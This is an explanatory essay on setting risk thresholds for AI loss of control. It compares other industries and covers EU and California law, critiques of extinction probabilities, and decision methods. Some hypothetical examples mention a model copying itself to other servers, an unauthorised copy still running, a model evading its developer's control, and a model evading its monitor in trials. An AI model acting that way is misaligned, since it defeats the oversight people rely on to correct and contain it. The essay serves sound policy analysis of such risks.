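A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer or regulator says action is required. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how regulators use such thresholds in other industries.

| Industry | Event | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
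| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor per year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| US aviation | Critical system failure | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

What a threshold means depends on its units. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year, a failure that happens once in a billion flight hours will occur about once a century. A hundred reactors that each exactly met the American limit for core damage would also have about one such accident a century.

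A threshold is only as useful as the estimate compared with it. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of meltdown risk was half of today's American limit for core damage, but the later estimate based on precursors was 23 times the limit.

British regulators rely less on fixed numbers. Operators have to reduce risks until the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A company may therefore have to make a cheap fix even if its overall risk is already small. But the regulator has to judge each plant individually.

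Behrens and Özcan found that, in the industries they studied, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough. AI companies have mostly set their own risk limits.

### Setting a risk threshold for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how AI developers could use similar thresholds. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points its system may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. The paper argues that such limits are more principled than limits on capability, because they concern the harm that people want to avoid. However, current risk estimates are unreliable, so it recommends that developers use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

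A threshold for loss-of-control risk would need to specify whether it applies to each AI model or to all models combined. Suppose a regulator allows each model a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If 50 models are in use and each just meets the limit, the total risk is about 0.5% a year. A limit on the total would keep the risk from adding up this way, but regulators would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies.

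A limit on the probability of losing control of advanced AI would need to reflect the severity of the event. Suppose a large release of radioactivity from a reactor would kill 1,000 people. If its probability is one in a million per year, expected deaths are 0.001 a year. The probability of human extinction would have to be about one in eight trillion per year to keep expected deaths that low. Nobody could show that an advanced AI system met this limit, so using it would amount to a ban. A regulator who chose a looser limit would be accepting more expected deaths from AI than from a reactor, and would have to explain why.

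OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions connected with the AI Action Summit, warns against relying too much on the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Participants said similar thresholds would be hard to set for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which consulted the public and 166 experts, likewise started from the premise that nobody had established which thresholds would be appropriate.

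### Acting on capability instead

A capability threshold requires action when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how likely harm is. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that when a model crosses a threshold, companies examine it more closely and, in some cases, strengthen its safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

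Suppose a company will tolerate a 0.01% risk of catastrophe. It thinks that a model able to copy itself to other servers would have a 2% chance of causing one under current safeguards, and that other models pose no such risk. The company can keep those safeguards only if the chance that its model has this ability is 0.5% or less. In an earlier example, a reassuring test result lowered that chance from 30% to about 8%, which would still be far too high.

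The capability threshold depends on the 2% figure without showing it, and that figure is the hardest to justify. If the right figure is 20%, a model with only a 0.5% chance of having the ability would pose ten times the risk the company tolerates. Still, a capability threshold is a clearer instruction for staff than a risk threshold.

Governments also need to decide when an incident calls for an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for this. A rule such as "respond if an unauthorised copy is still running after an hour" would not require anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe during the emergency.

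### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls begin on 2 August 2026.

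Under Commitment 4 of the code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on their assessment before putting a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The code allows companies to estimate probability and severity qualitatively, and they may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Their acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers based on capabilities, but the code doesn't set a maximum probability of losing control.

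An estimate of "very low" would still not be enough on its own, because companies have to model the risk and explain their decision. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the state of the art for risk modelling and that specialists don't agree on it. A company could therefore argue that careful verbal reasoning is the best available method for modelling loss of control, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting that argument.

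*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore sets a minimum severity, but one company could take "material" to mean a probability of 0.1% and another could take it to mean 5%.

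SB 53 doesn't require a numerical estimate either. Large developers choose their own methods and thresholds, though they must follow the approach they publish. The deadlines for reporting incidents are fixed, however. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone or causes major property damage.

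### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They have no objection to such forecasts as academic research, but they oppose governments using them to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning companies from releasing models that anyone can download. They argue that a government should be able to justify such a policy to the people it affects, and that a forecaster's opinion isn't enough to do so.

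Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

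This objection is mostly right about precise figures. Freitas-Groff's comparisons gave widely different probabilities, and no one could say which was best. But the objection applies equally to low estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, which would reveal little about future systems.

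Deductive estimates come from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid would hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have seen and the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable theory, because the risk depends on future technology and on what people do about it.

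Researchers have since built more detailed models of AI risk, but this objection still applies to loss of control, because nobody can yet derive how often a future system would try to escape.

A forecaster without adequate data or theory can only offer a subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

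They also argue that a good forecasting record can't show whether someone overestimates the probability of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different questions, an analyst would need about a trillion questions to reliably identify the better forecaster using the Brier score.

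This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. Looking only at the low forecasts takes even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that are actually one-in-a-million. Almost certainly none will happen, a result that would be less than 5% likely if 1% were right. So people can catch this error when there are enough rare events to check. The lack of similar events is a much better reason to doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe.

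Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They set aside reasons for the opposite bias because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for restrictions, but AI companies also use low risk ratings to justify releasing models that could harm people who never agreed to the risk, so those ratings deserve the same scrutiny.

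### Can a government avoid using a number?

A common reply is that every decision implies a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose the government in the opening example refuses to spend $2 billion on safeguards. If it accepts the other figures and cares only about expected cost, it must think the risk is below 0.04%. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that companies already accept some level of risk when they release a model, whether or not they say how much.

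This reply shows that leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgment. But the refusal implies only an upper limit on the risk, which could be 0.03% or zero, and the government may have refused because it doubted that the safeguards would work. The reply also doesn't show that any published estimate is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that officials have rough probabilities in mind and still deny that those probabilities justify restricting other people.

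Another reply is that governments can use a range. If the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, officials don't need to choose a single figure such as 3.7%. In the opening example, the range supports using safeguards but doesn't settle whether to stop the project, and that seems to match what officials know.

Even when the risk is given as a range, people can still dispute the ends of that range. If sceptics insist that the risk could be as low as 0.001%, the range no longer supports safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the lower end needs justification as well as the upper one. But it is easier to justify the claim that the risk is above 0.04% than to justify an exact estimate, and the decision may not require anything more precise.

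In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can track whose predictions about AI progress come true. She sees probabilities as a complement to scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, so they partly agree with her.

Governments can also ask what a disaster would cost without estimating its probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could show whether insurers would be able to pay for a loss of control that caused a billion dollars in damage, but it would be much less useful for a permanent loss of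 control, because insurers might no longer exist afterward.

### Expected value

Someone who decides by expected value picks the option with the lowest expected cost, as in the opening example, or the highest expected benefit. This requires a probability for each outcome under each option and a way to compare the outcomes' values.

Averaging estimates can make a decision depend heavily on the highest one. If the government gives equal weight to estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, their average is about 7%, and stopping the project is the cheapest option. If the highest estimate were 5% instead, the average would be about 2%, and adding safeguards would be the cheapest. An official who wanted a particular decision could get it by inviting or excluding one pessimist.

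The problem is worse when someone assigns an enormous value to humanity's survival. Suppose they estimate that 10 quadrillion people might ever live, and count all of them. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, so they should prefer it to a policy certain to save 9,000 people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk from AI, so an advocate could use this reasoning to justify almost any policy.

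This is a good reason to distrust expected value when the result depends on a tiny, invented probability, but a weaker one when the probability is 1% or 10%. Most people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of dying this year, even without considering future generations. The dispute is then about whether the 1% is accurate.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, they can compare a policy against the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

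A low estimate is easy to misuse if it assumes that people will probably act to reduce the risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are 90% likely to regulate AI effectively, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall estimate is 1.45%. A politician who cites this figure as proof that regulation is unnecessary would be arguing against the regulation that is the main reason the estimate is so low.

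### Precaution

Under a precautionary approach, a government can act on a plausible pathway to severe or irreversible harm, even if nobody can estimate its probability. It might require a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. This approach suits the qualitative evidence for loss of control, which is much better for showing that it is plausible than for estimating how likely it is.

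The approach gives clear advice only when one option seems much safer than the others. Stopping a careful company's project could leave a more reckless competitor in the lead, and delaying useful AI could delay new medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of this if such risks are so hard to estimate. When both action and inaction could plausibly lead to disaster, officials have to judge which is more likely to do so.

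Without that comparison, people can use precaution to defend what they already want, whether they oppose AI and describe a frightening way for a model to escape or run a company that wants to move faster and describe a frightening competitor. Requiring proof of safety can also become a permanent ban if nobody specifies what evidence would be enough.

### Measures that work across many estimates

Officials can also look for measures that work reasonably well whichever estimate is right. They need a range of probabilities and some idea of how each measure would perform across it, but they don't have to agree on a single figure. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach and want policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible.

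At all three estimates, the safeguards in the opening example are better than doing nothing. But if the risk is 20%, the expected cost with the safeguards is still about a trillion dollars, five times the cost of stopping the project. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies should help if the risk is high. If policymakers consider only measures that everyone supports, they may find only cheap ones that are far too weak.

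A government can account for this by comparing regrets. The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the cheapest option at the same level of risk. In the opening example, the largest possible regret is $1,800 billion for doing nothing, $802 billion for safeguards and $193 billion for stopping. A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would stop the project. But if the highest estimate were 5% instead of 20%, it would choose safeguards, whose largest regret would fall to $52 billion. This method avoids averaging the estimates, but someone can still manipulate the result by choosing the range of estimates.

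The government can sometimes avoid committing to one option by requiring safeguards now and announcing what evidence would lead it to stop the project. For example, it could announce that it will stop the project if independent testers find that the model evades its monitor in more than 1% of trials. This works only if the evidence would appear early enough and the government would still be able to act on it.

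### When a low number justifies deployment

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Suppose a regulator bans models with more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe but doesn't specify a time period. A company whose model has a 0.4% risk per year could report about 0.1% per quarter. It could also count only permanent losses of control, assume that every customer follows the safety instructions, or ask several analysts for estimates and publish the lowest.

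A company could honestly conclude that the risk is within its tolerance and still be wrong. In the earlier example, the calculated risk was one in a million (0.0001%), but allowing for the chance that the model was flawed raised the estimate to 0.0101%, just above a tolerance of 0.01%.

Specifying the event, period and conditions in the rule would prevent the simplest tricks. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a tolerance set in advance. Auditors could check whether a developer had left out a pathway or ignored an unfavourable test. The probability would still be subjective, and the auditors might share the developer's assumptions. But the developer would find it harder to choose the analyst, the event and the acceptable level of risk after seeing which combination allowed it to release its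 model.
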